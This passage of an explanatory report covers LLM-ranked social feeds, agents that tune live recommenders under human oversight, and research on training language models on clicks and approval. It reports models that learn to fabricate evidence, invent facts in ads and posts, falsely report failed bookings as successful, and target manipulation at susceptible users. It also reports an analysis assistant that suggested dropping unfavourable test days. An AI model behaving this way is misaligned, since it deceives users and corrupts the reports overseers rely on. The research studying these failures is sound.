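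4. The software orders the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, using one of four presets that the user picks.

Bonsai measures popularity as likes plus three times reposts plus twice replies, so a feed can still use engagement, but the user decides how much. The last step combines each post's places in three rankings. Suppose there are three posts, and first place earns 2 points, second 1 and third 0. If relevance has a weight of 0.6 and the other two rankings have 0.2 each, a post that comes first for relevance and last for the others scores 1.2. A post that comes second for relevance and first for the others scores 0.6 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.4 and goes on top. If relevance has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, the first post scores 1.6 and the second 1.2, so the more relevant post goes on top.

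Fifteen people used Bonsai for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025 and built 36 feeds. Twenty of the feeds covered several topics. For 23 feeds, participants requested particular formats, such as links to papers, and for 15 they asked to filter something out. One participant wanted to read researchers' posts about their research but not their posts about politics, and following or muting an account can't separate the two. Another enjoyed being able to like or reply to a post without worrying about how that would affect the feed.

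Seven people judged posts from 14 randomly chosen feeds against the instructions. They rated 70% as relevant or better and 16% as irrelevant, and said Bonsai should have excluded another 7%. The study had no comparison feed, so it's unclear how much of the 70% came from GPT-4o's scoring and how much from choosing good sources.

Getting these benefits took effort. Four participants spent extra time on their feeds and thought it worthwhile, and five were content after minimal edits. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either gave up on it or built a different one. One of the six had asked for people living nearby, and Bonsai, which has no location data, produced a feed without indicating that it couldn't meet the request. Another participant wanted more control but added, "I also want to continue to be lazy". All but one of the 15 participants were academics, and several disliked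 Bluesky's default feed, so most people would probably put in less effort.

### An agent that reorders the platform's list

iAgent reorders a platform's recommendations to fit a written instruction, whereas Bonsai finds its own posts. *InstructAgent* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents iAgent as a shield between the user and the recommender. A language model works out what knowledge the instruction calls for, looks up more if necessary, and reorders the list. Because language models sometimes invent items, the software then compares the new list with the original and has the model try again if the items don't match.

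A more elaborate version also keeps a written profile of its user. The software shows the model one item that the person chose and one that they didn't, and prompts it to predict which one they chose. It then gives the model the answer, along with any review the person wrote, and the model revises the profile. The profile is based only on that person's behaviour, which should help people whose tastes differ from those of the most active users. The most active users can still influence the recommendations through the platform's original list.

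On four datasets of books, films and local businesses, this version beat the best existing methods by an average of 16.6% on ranking measures. But a language model, rather than the people in the data, wrote the instructions, using each person's review of the item that the agent then had to find. If someone had praised a thriller for its twists, the instruction might ask for a thriller with twists, and that same book would be the right answer. Xu and colleagues filtered out instructions that made the item too easy to identify, but the rest still contained clues about what the person chose next.

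The benchmark therefore can't include users who ask for less of what they keep clicking on, though a shield would be most useful to them. It also doesn't show whether iAgent would help on a live platform, where the list may contain nothing the user wants. In *AgentRecommender*, Sato (2026) proposes having agents build the whole recommender on the user's side, using a language model's knowledge and ability to investigate, without additional data. The user would then depend less on the platform's choices and more on the model's.

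### Sliders for 19 values

Topics and instructions are not the only way to say what a feed should contain. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let people adjust how much it expresses each of the 19 Schwartz values that Epstein and colleagues used in their study of X. GPT-4o reads a post's text, images and links and scores each value from 0 (absent or contradicted) to 6 (strongly expressed). The user sets a slider for each value between −1 and 1, and the software computes:

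score = slider(caring) × label(caring) + slider(achievement) × label(achievement) + …

It then sorts the posts by score, keeping the platform's order for ties. In this invented example, the user sets caring to 1, tries two settings for achievement, and leaves the other sliders at zero.

| Post | Caring label | Achievement label | Score, achievement at 0.5 | Score, achievement at −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
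| Neighbours cook for a family with a sick child | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A nurse wins a prize for her research | 3 | 5 | 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 | 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 |

The nurse's post comes first when the slider is at 0.5 and far behind when it is at −0.5. But if GPT-4o had given the post a 2 for caring instead of a 3, it would have scored 4.5 and come second in both cases. Errors of that size are common. On 4,562 posts that people had also labelled, GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human score by a mean of 0.95 points.

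The researchers reply that people disagree just as much. A single rater's score differed from the average of the other raters' scores by 1.07 points. The comparison slightly favours GPT-4o, because the average used to judge each person includes one fewer rater and is therefore noisier. Still, the model seems to label values about as well as a typical person. Newer models may do better, but if two readers disagree about whether a post expresses caring, no single label can suit both. The researchers suggest building classifiers for different groups of users. They also warn that language models may favour Western values, a bias their American sample couldn't reveal.

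Another limitation is that the scale doesn't distinguish opposing a value from not mentioning it. A post that mocks tolerance gets the same zero for tolerance as a photo of someone's lunch. Turning up the tolerance slider raises tolerant posts above both but can't push the mocking post below the photo.

### Can people recognise their own settings?

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X completed a questionnaire about their values. For each person's top four values in turn, the software sorted about 270 posts from that person's For You feed by that value alone. Participants saw the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's order, without being told which was which, and chose the feed they thought contained more of the value. They chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 90% for caring but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting other people (47%).

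In the second, 250 people moved the sliders themselves and watched the feed change. They then saw pairs of feeds made from new posts and tried to pick the one that used their settings. The right-hand column below shows an estimate of how often they recognised it, assuming they otherwise guessed at random. For example, recognising it 23% of the time and guessing right in half of the remaining 77% gives 61.5% correct picks.

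| How the feed was ranked | Correct choices | Estimated true recognition |
|---|---|---|
| One top value from the questionnaire | 76.1% | 52% |
| One slider moved | 72.6% | 45% |
| More than one slider moved | 61.5% | 23% |

Recognition was lower with several sliders than with one, but adding more sliders after that made little further difference. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues think this is because people struggle to keep several values in mind at once and sometimes disagree with the labels. Many people who adjust several sliders would therefore have trouble telling whether the control had worked.

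The researchers also took 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders and compared each with X's ordering of the same posts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.06, meaning the two orders agreed on about 53% of pairs. They conclude that current ranking doesn't reflect the values people want to see. The correlation is weak evidence for that, because sorting the posts by length might also give a correlation near zero. Epstein and colleagues offer better evidence, having found that X amplifies values at odds with its users' own. Neither slider experiment tested whether people would choose the new feed over X's in daily use.

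If they did, their feeds could become the echo chambers that Epstein warned of. A few Bonsai users had the same worry, and one felt uneasy about writing such rules down but admitted that an ordinary feed had the same effect. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far a user can move a value from its usual level. For example, if tradition appeared in 2% to 12% of posts in most people's feeds, a user could cut it to 2% but not to zero. They also suggest adding widely appealing posts that express opposing values. They tested neither idea, and a limit would give some of the user's control back to whoever set it.

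### Moving hostile posts on X

Researchers can use the same kind of labelling to study how a feed affects people. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues reported such an experiment in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025). Their browser extension intercepted each participant's For You feed and sent it to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party. These included support for partisan violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgments of political facts. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile, and they made up about one in ten of the posts that participants saw.

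The 1,256 participants were Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer during the 2024 presidential campaign. The extension left all feeds unchanged for three days, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, with 529, it added hostile posts that matched the reader's own politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds stayed unchanged throughout.

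| Difference from the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party after the experiment (0 to 100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using the feed (0 to 100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The 95% confidence intervals for warmth run from 0.15 to 4.06 and from −4.79 to −0.17, so either effect could be tiny. But the effects point in opposite directions, as expected, and surveys inside the feed gave similar results, which makes the finding more convincing than either experiment alone. Meta's earlier experiment, which cut posts from like-minded sources, found no effect on polarisation. A post's hostility may matter more than whether it comes from the reader's own side, though the two studies also differed in platform and year.

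Piccardi and colleagues compare the size of the change in warmth to about three years of rising polarisation in the United States. The comparison is not a measure of how long the change lasts. They took their final measurement the day after the experiment, and by then the effects on anger and sadness were no longer detectable.

Accounts differ on whether showing people fewer hostile posts reduced engagement. The preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), reports no statistically significant change. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group. According to The Decoder's *study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, which covers the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. Both accounts suggest that any loss was small.

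Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing from the feeds because of concerns about censorship. Someone who scrolled far enough would still find the demoted posts, but the 91% fall in exposure shows that few people did, so re-ranking can come close to removal in practice.

### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

A one-week study on one platform can't show whether such effects would last or appear elsewhere. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankers, three from a competition the researchers held and two of their own. Their extension changed volunteers' Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months around the 2024 election. The 9,386 people in the analysis each had either one of the five rankers below or an unchanged feed.

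| Ranker | What it did | Effect on polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts showing qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered insults, moral outrage and attacks on identity | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
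| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model thought both parties' average supporters would value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted news from 95 credible outlets with varied politics | −0.044 |

Across all five, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. Part of that narrowing came from people feeling less warm towards their own party, so it isn't quite the same improvement that Piccardi and colleagues measured.

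The result is also less certain than one would expect from a study this large. Stray and colleagues chose ten main outcomes in advance. At a 5% significance threshold, ten tests would produce an average of 0.5 false positives even if the rankers had no effect, and the fall in polarisation was significant only at that threshold. However, all five estimates are in the same direction, and they agree with the experiment on X. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, but the researchers found no sign that dropouts differed between groups.

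The other two significant results were for active time and user experience. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so a less polarising feed doesn't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. People also reported slightly worse experiences on social media, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both inserted posts from accounts that people hadn't chosen to follow. The study found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

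Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted such a ranker for everyone, because creators would adapt and the change would reach phones. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate whatever the classifier scores highly.

The researchers dropped several classifiers. The one for "nuance" mostly detected long comments, so people using a slider with that label might have selected for length without knowing it. The classifiers for profanity, flirtation and sexually explicit language too often flagged constructive posts.

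### Access and cost

Experiments on platform features usually need the platform's cooperation, which platforms rarely give (CSMaP, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025). Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, told Science Media Centre Spain that re-ranking feeds in the browser overcomes an obstacle that had seemed insurmountable.

Browser extensions that re-rank feeds work less well as everyday products. They didn't reach phone apps, where most people use social media, and the one for X added about three seconds when a feed first opened. An extension that only re-ranks can't recover posts that the platform left out. A platform could also break an extension by changing how its site delivers posts. Bonsai avoids most of these problems because Bluesky lets outside developers supply feeds, but those developers can't put their controls inside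 the app.

Testing is expensive too. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2024), which announced the competition, put the cost of recruiting and paying participants at about $50,000 per ranker. The running cost depends on the design. Bonsai must judge each post separately for each user, because relevance depends on what that user asked for. With a million users and 1,000 new posts each per day, it would make a billion judgments a day. Value labels are the same for everyone, so each post needs labeling only once. If those users drew on five million different posts a day, the sliders would need five million labels, one two-hundredth as many.

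El Malki and colleagues accept that their design is too slow and expensive for a large platform. They suggest using language models to set and refine people's goals, while cheaper models that compare embeddings do most of the ranking. With that change, users could no longer trace a post's rank to a written judgment.

### Whoever supplies the labels

An outside tool shifts some power from the platform to the company behind the labelling model. Bonsai, the value sliders and Challenging Stereotypes all used OpenAI's GPT-4o for labelling. Google's Jigsaw unit supplied the classifiers for the two Bridging rankers and partly funded their testing.

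If a supplier updated its model and the new version detected one more sign of hostility in the average political post, many posts that used to score three out of eight would score four, cross the threshold and drop down the feed. This would happen without any user moving a slider or any researcher changing a rule, and people might not notice. In the experiment on X, 74% of participants said the extension had made no difference to their experience, even though it could make them warmer or colder towards the other party.

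Users would be safer if they could change model suppliers. El Malki and colleagues built Bonsai so that another model, including one that people run themselves, can replace GPT-4o. A tool's developer could also keep a fixed set of posts with human labels, test each new version of the model on it, and publish how many posts would move and who posted them.

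## CORAL: a language-model agent that tunes a live recommender

Bonsai and the value sliders use a language model to judge posts. Meta has used one to adjust the settings of its own recommenders. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent, which is a language model that software calls repeatedly and that acts through tools. Every three days the agent reviews a recommender's performance, changes some of the recommender's settings and later checks the effect. It receives only aggregate statistics and never picks individual videos or posts.

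Engineers normally choose these settings by hand, including how many candidates each retrieval source may supply. Because testing a change can take weeks, many settings stay the same while content and audiences change.

### The problem it solves

Azhar and colleagues call a full set of settings s. In cycle t, those settings produce an outcome J_t(s), here engagement, and cost c_t(s) to run. The best settings are the ones that:

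maximise J_t(s), subject to c_t(s) ≤ B

B is a fixed operating budget. The platform's staff choose both the outcome and the budget. They can also reverse the problem and have the agent cut costs while keeping engagement at a target level.

The best settings change over time. A football tournament, for example, may make one source of videos unusually popular for a month. The agent therefore tries to keep this total small over many cycles:

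total shortfall = Σ [J_t(best settings) − J_t(chosen settings)]

Nobody knows the best settings, so nobody can calculate how far the agent's settings fall short of them. The agent has to infer the best settings from averages, without seeing the shifts in taste and content that affect those averages. An A/B test compares the agent's settings with the old ones, so it can measure an improvement but not how much more was possible.

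### One three-day cycle

On a video service, the software first collects statistics for each retrieval source, including how many videos the source supplied, how many survived the later stages, and how many led to engaged views. It also retrieves a memory of the last three cycles, which contains earlier statistics, the agent's written assessments, and its past settings with their estimated effects. The model then estimates the effect of its last change and proposes an increase or a cut for each source, with a reason and a confidence level.

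A language model's proposed numbers may exceed the budget, so a numerical optimiser checks them. If they do, the optimiser replaces the proposal with the closest one that stays within the budget. In this invented example, the budget is 1,000 candidates, which all count equally towards it, and "closest" means the smallest sum of squared differences from the original proposal.

| Source | Current | Agent's proposal | After the optimiser |
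|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 400 | 300 | 260 |
| Videos like those recently watched | 400 | 540 | 500 |
| New uploads | 200 | 280 | 240 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,120 | 1,000 |

The proposal is 120 over budget, so the optimiser cuts each source by 40. This guarantees that the proposal meets the budget, but the optimiser has no information about whether the change helps users.

The software then applies the settings to the live recommender, leaves them in place for three days and records the effect in memory. The model's parameters never change, so it learns only from what the software puts in its prompt.

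When there is no A/B test, the agent compares the period before a change with the period after it. With three-day periods, this comparison could easily mislead the agent. If people watch more at weekends, a change made on Sunday night will look harmful even if it had no effect. An A/B test avoids the problem because it measures both groups over the same days. Azhar and colleagues chose three days and three cycles as sensible defaults and did not tune them.

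The agent makes about ten calls to the language model per cycle, however many people use the service. The estimated cost of each deployment was tens of dollars.

### The two live tests

The first test was on a large video service. The agent's first proposal slightly raised watch time but didn't significantly change the number of viewing sessions. In the second round it moved the budget more aggressively, overcorrected, and had no significant effect. After several more cycles, its settings raised sessions by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% at no extra serving cost.

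The agent then set separate budgets for different groups of users. For new users with little history, it favoured sources that rely on a video's content and the current context, and their sessions rose by 0.23%. This fits LinkedIn's results for members with little history.

The second test was on a different platform, where the agent chose how much computation to spend on each group of users. More computation allows more thorough retrieval and ranking. In the first round, the agent saved millions of dollars a year. It then extended the change to more groups, which increased the savings by 44% without significantly changing engagement.

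Azhar and colleagues give no confidence intervals, so it's unclear how large a loss of engagement the second test could have missed. They also say that the agent's decisions improve with experience, but three rounds, one of which was a setback, are weak evidence for that. The agent replaced retrieval shares of a kind that engineers set by hand and seldom revise. The paper doesn't test a conventional optimiser running every three days, which might have done as well, so the results show that frequent retuning can help but not that it requires a language model.

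### YouTube's agents rewrite the ranker

In *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave agents at YouTube more freedom. The agents run on Gemini 2.5 Pro and edit the code of the model that ranks videos on the page where people watch them. An offline agent proposes changes and tests them on logs. An online agent picks the most promising changes for A/B tests and ends those with disappointing results. Both agents consult a shared journal of earlier experiments.

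The offline agent can change the network's structure or how it learns, and can compare these changes by their prediction error. It can also rewrite the reward used in training. Prediction error isn't a valid way to compare rewards, because predicting clicks alone is easier than predicting both clicks and satisfaction. The agent instead uses measures such as how well the model's predictions match long watches, so the search for a better definition of value still relies on engagement.

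These are four of the published results, with 95% confidence intervals. Wang and colleagues don't say what the two measures are.

| Change | Measure for all of YouTube | Measure for that page |
|---|---|---|
| New training algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network design | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| New term in the reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
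| Retuned reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The new reward term reflects whether someone is actively engaging with the site. For the last change, engineers had spent several months looking for settings that improved both measures, but the agent found some in two weeks. On average, the agents' improvements beat 64% of the engineers' launches from the previous six months on the YouTube-wide measure and 73% on the page's own measure.

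This is stronger evidence than Meta gives for CORAL, but it covers only changes that did well enough to report. The system can run around 100 experiments a week. If 100 useless changes went to live tests, two or three would look like significant improvements by chance at the usual 5% threshold. Retesting each winner on new users would filter out such false positives.

The designs may also be less original than they sound. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the new network design resembles a known technique. In *AutoRSE*, Tian, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave several coding agents 12 hours to improve each of six published recommenders. Offline scores rose by an average of 16.1%, mainly because the agents tuned settings, changed training procedures and combined models. The agents rarely invented new algorithms, and did better when the researchers supplied ideas. This lack of originality matters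 less for CORAL, which is only meant to tune a recommender.

### Goals and guardrails

An agent can improve its target while making something else worse. In *MLE Agents*, Li, Liang and Raj (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to redesign the ranker for search suggestions at Meta. The agents tried 1,097 changes and kept 325. The final model raised the number of searches by 0.23% (95% interval 0.08% to 0.38%), but suggestions took longer to appear. The agents' objective measured only prediction quality, so it did not penalize the delay. Engineers found the delay because the live test tracked speed as a guardrail, a measure that a change should not make worse.

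*AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Gemini agents that tune scoring weights and similar settings for Google Discover, a feed of articles and videos. Guardrails require secondary measures to stay above a minimum. When the agents tuned the settings for variety, a diversity measure rose by 3.43% and engagement by 0.2% to 0.3%. An agent can therefore improve a measure other than engagement if someone makes it one of the agent's goals.

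Kuaishou's agent for online shopping allows trade-offs. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, score each experiment roughly as:

utility = gains on main measures − λ × losses on guardrails

Suppose a change raises sales by 1.0% and cuts return visits by 0.4%, with both measures weighted equally. The utility is 0.6 if λ is 1, so the change looks good, but −0.2 if λ is 3, so it looks bad. A floor that allowed return visits to fall by no more than 0.2% would rule out the change in both cases. Whoever sets λ is deciding how many sales are worth a lost visit. In the live test, sales rose by 4.8%, and Jiang and colleagues report gains on the guardrails too.

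*AgentX* (2026) describes a broader Kuaishou system that proposes changes, writes the code and evaluates the test results. In three weeks it turned 374 ideas into 10 launches. Eight changed the main feed and together raised time in the app by 0.561%. A severe loss on a guardrail metric blocks a launch, while people review moderate losses and can accept them if the gain is large enough.

In one case, the system tried promoting videos that people shared, saved or replayed after watching. Bait-like clips can attract the same behaviour, and the first test gave only weak gains. The agents then added a quality threshold and other constraints to the formula, after which watch time rose by 0.071% and the guardrail metrics stayed stable. The reported results don't include a measure of bait, so they don't show whether people saw less of it.

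Automated testing also makes it easier to find a flattering result. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that helps Meta's staff analyse A/B tests. Ordinary code calculates every figure it reports, and people decide what to launch. Even so, the assistant sometimes suggested removing days with unfavourable results. Checking many measures also makes a flattering result more likely. If a change does nothing and someone checks 20 independent measures at the 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant (1 − 0.95²⁰).

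Meta now audits the assistant's sessions for such practices. Daley and colleagues say launch decisions should be based on measures, success criteria and a duration that staff set before the test begins. An agent that tries new settings every three days and remembers which ones seemed to work also needs these set in advance.

### What people still control

| System | What people set | When people review |
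|---|---|---|
| Azhar and colleagues: resource settings at Meta | Objective, budget, allowed range for each setting | After changes go live |
| Wang and colleagues: YouTube ranker | Initial research idea, main measures | After the live test |
| Li and colleagues: search ranker at Meta | Objective, direction of the search | Before the live test, which engineers run |
| Wu and colleagues: settings for Google Discover | Measures, floors, allowed ranges | Before each live test |
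| *AgentX*: Kuaishou feeds | Goals, list of permitted settings, guardrails | When choosing ideas, and when a guardrail raises a warning |

CORAL's supervisors track the agent's decisions and their effects, but the agent doesn't wait for approval. A three-day cycle produces about 120 sets of settings a year, or about 6,000 individual settings if there are ten retrieval sources and five groups of users. A supervisor could watch the totals and stop the agent if something went wrong, but would have trouble judging each change. The agent's written reasons may help, though a plausible reason is not evidence that a change worked.

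Azhar and colleagues want to gradually replace this supervision with automated guardrails. They list feasibility checks, limits on the size of each change, and safety constraints, which they don't specify. The first two control what the agent may do and how fast, but neither tests whether people are better off. *AutoLR* (2026) describes similar automation that stops at preparing a change for launch review. People still handle the review meeting, although the long-term goal includes automating live tests and rollout.

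Frequent changes also make outside inspection harder, because a published list of CORAL's settings could be out of date in three days. An auditor would need a log of every change, with the statistics the agent received and the effect it recorded.

### Harms missing from the signals

The CORAL paper doesn't show that the agent harmed anyone, but it didn't measure most of the harms that matter here. The agent mainly reads engagement and cost for each source or group of users, which suggests that it would count extra viewing as a success even if people regretted it. It would probably also miss a change in hostility towards the other political party, which Piccardi and colleagues could detect only by asking people.

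CORAL can also misjudge changes that take effect slowly, because its memory covers only about nine days. If it had been running when YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, it would probably have reversed the change after the early fall in watch time, before watch time recovered.

The agent might also cut the budget for new uploads if these videos led to fewer engaged views than established ones. Creators could then upload less, and an A/B test would largely miss that decline. Kuaishou was able to find large drops in views of new videos because it measured those views separately.

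Averages can hide losses to small groups. If 2% of users lose 5% of their engagement and everyone else is unaffected, the total falls by about 0.1%, which a test might not detect. CORAL's separate budgets help when the groups are well chosen, as the result for new users shows. But that test grouped users by how active they were and how long they had been members, so a problem affecting speakers of one language could go unnoticed. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their paper doesn't discuss badly specified rewards or unequal effects on users.

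CORAL accepts any measured outcome, so staff could add survey answers, views of new videos and results by language to its objective or guardrails. But surveys would be too noisy for a three-day cycle. With 1,000 answers from each group and about 70% of people satisfied, the margin of error on the difference between groups is about 4 percentage points, while the agent's effects on engagement were less than a quarter of one percent. Meta would need to survey two groups for months, one whose settings the agent controls and one whose settings it never touches, and have people decide whether the agent should continue.

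## Language models trained on clicks, votes and user approval

A recommender can only promote items that somebody has already made, so it cannot put a false headline about a bombing at the top of a feed unless someone has written one. A language model can write the headline itself, and if engineers train it on people's responses, it will write more of whatever got a response. On most platforms, human creators make the items and adjust them to what gets a response, but they adapt more slowly than a model and have reputations to lose.

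### Ads written for clicks

Meta has trained a model this way. Its Text Generation tool offers advertisers several rewrites of their ad text, and they choose which ones to run. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a version called AdLlama, built from Llama 2 Chat with 7 billion parameters. The engineers collected pairs of past ads that differed only in their text. They trained a reward model to give the higher score to the text with the higher click-through rate, then trained the language model to maximise:

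reward model's score − β × (distance from the original model) − α × (length of the text)

The engineers choose β and α. The distance term keeps AdLlama's writing close to that of the model it started from, and the length term discourages long ads. Nothing in the formula directly rewards accuracy.

For ten weeks in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate a curated set of ads. The click-through rate was 6.7% higher with AdLlama, at about 3.3% compared with 3.1%. The published standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.7% to 13% for that increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations of their ads. The main analysis covers clicks, views and numbers of ads, but not whether the new text was true. Advertisers have to approve each variation, which gives some protection against false text, but they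 also profit from clicks. Meta's delivery system then favours the variations that perform best, so both the generation and the selection of ads push towards engagement.

### Moloch's Bargain

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how learning to win over an audience changes a model's other behaviour. The title is their name for competitive success that makes behaviour less honest or safe. Two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon listings, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The prompts told the models to stay faithful to the source. A model wrote two versions for each item, and GPT-4o-mini played 20 different people who each commented on both and picked one.

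El and Zou tried two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning keeps the version that most of the audience picked and trains the model to write more like it. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each audience member said about the two versions, which carries information about why one of them won. Each trained model then competed against its untrained self on 1,024 new items, and GPT-4o checked the texts for problems. These are the results for text feedback:

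| Task | Model | Contests the trained model won | Problem | Texts with it before training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
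| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. Posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly more common with both models.

The paper's abstract makes these changes sound larger. It reports a 7.5% engagement boost on social media with 188.6% more disinformation. The 7.5% is Qwen's 57.5% win rate minus the 50% that would mean a tie, not a rise in likes. The 188.6% is the increase from 1.7 to 4.8 posts per hundred. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. With rejection fine-tuning, Llama's misrepresentation rose by 5.7%.

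"Disinformation" here means numbers in a post that weren't in the source article, as judged by GPT-4o. For example, one post gave a death toll of 80 for a bombing in Pakistan that had killed at least 78 people, according to the article. This check misses false claims that contain no numbers, and it would flag a correct figure that the model writing the post knew from elsewhere.

It's also unclear how much the audience rewarded dishonesty. Qwen's misrepresentation in sales pitches rose by 40% (about four extra pitches in 1,024), but its pitches hardly won more often. Fine-tuning on any set of pitches might make a model less careful about its source. Training another copy on versions picked at random would have tested this, but El and Zou don't report such a comparison.

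### How far to trust a simulated audience

The 20 personas included fictional characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. The trained models again won more contests. On average, misrepresentation rose by 18% and populist language by 19%, but disinformation in elections didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell by 6%. The finding that training makes text more appealing is therefore more robust than the finding that it makes text less honest.

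They also tested Llama's sales pitches on 38 people. Given pairs of pitches for 49 products, participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, almost exactly the rate in the simulation. The simulated shoppers evidently predicted people's preferences well, at least for electronics. The published significance test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though each person made about 25 of them.

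Nobody in this test bought anything. One of the trained model's pitches described a watch case as silicone, though the listing didn't mention silicone. A real customer might discover the mistake, return the case and leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users could penalise fabrication because they know things that a simulated audience doesn't. But people usually click on an ad or like a post before checking its claims.

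### Inventing evidence for a jury

Fabrications are easier to count when the writer has a fixed list of facts. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used 1,221 trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A small Qwen3 model acted as prosecutor and had a list of the evidence. After each of three messages, a larger model acting as a juror reported the probability that it would convict. The reward was the rise in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

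Training raised the 4-billion-parameter prosecutor's average gain from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a maximum of 0.9, with a stubborn juror who started at 10%. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained model also fabricated more when it played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles it had not trained on. Honest methods such as logical argument also moved the juror, but the reward did not depend on whether the prosecutor used them or invented evidence.

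Wei and colleagues tried several remedies. Describing the acceptable and unacceptable methods in the prompt reduced the use of unacceptable ones by 6% to 14% before training, but the effect faded as training went on. Training the model to recognise fabrications made it almost perfectly accurate at doing so, but did not make its arguments more honest.

Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each kind of unacceptable method worked better. Suppose one speech raises the juror's probability by 0.8 using two such methods, while an honest speech raises it by 0.4. The first now gets a reward of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so training favours the honest speech. This penalty cut the number of unacceptable methods per trial by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness improved by only about a quarter. When the 8-billion-parameter model was first trained on honest examples from a stronger model, its persuasiveness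 improved by 48.5% and it used 60.5% fewer unacceptable methods. If a platform used such a penalty, any loss of persuasiveness would lower the figures it uses to judge success.

### Singling out susceptible users

The idea that approval training can produce manipulation aimed at particular people goes back to Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B, which its developers had already trained to behave safely, and simulated users who rated its replies. In each round, they trained the model towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated ones. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds:

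| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful they wanted to do | To encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a trip | Not hearing that the booking had failed | To report a successful booking, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | A choice that felt good in the short term | To leave out the drawbacks |
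| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first version, every user rewarded bad behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy users so that only a small share rewarded harmful advice. Even when that share was 2%, the model learned to give harmful advice to those users and appropriate advice to the rest. It could identify those users from background information in the prompt, which described some users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the researchers removed those descriptions.

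An invented example shows why 2% is enough. Suppose 98 of 100 users approve of honest advice 80% of the time and harmful advice 10% of the time. The other two approve of honest advice 20% of the time and harmful advice 90% of the time.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
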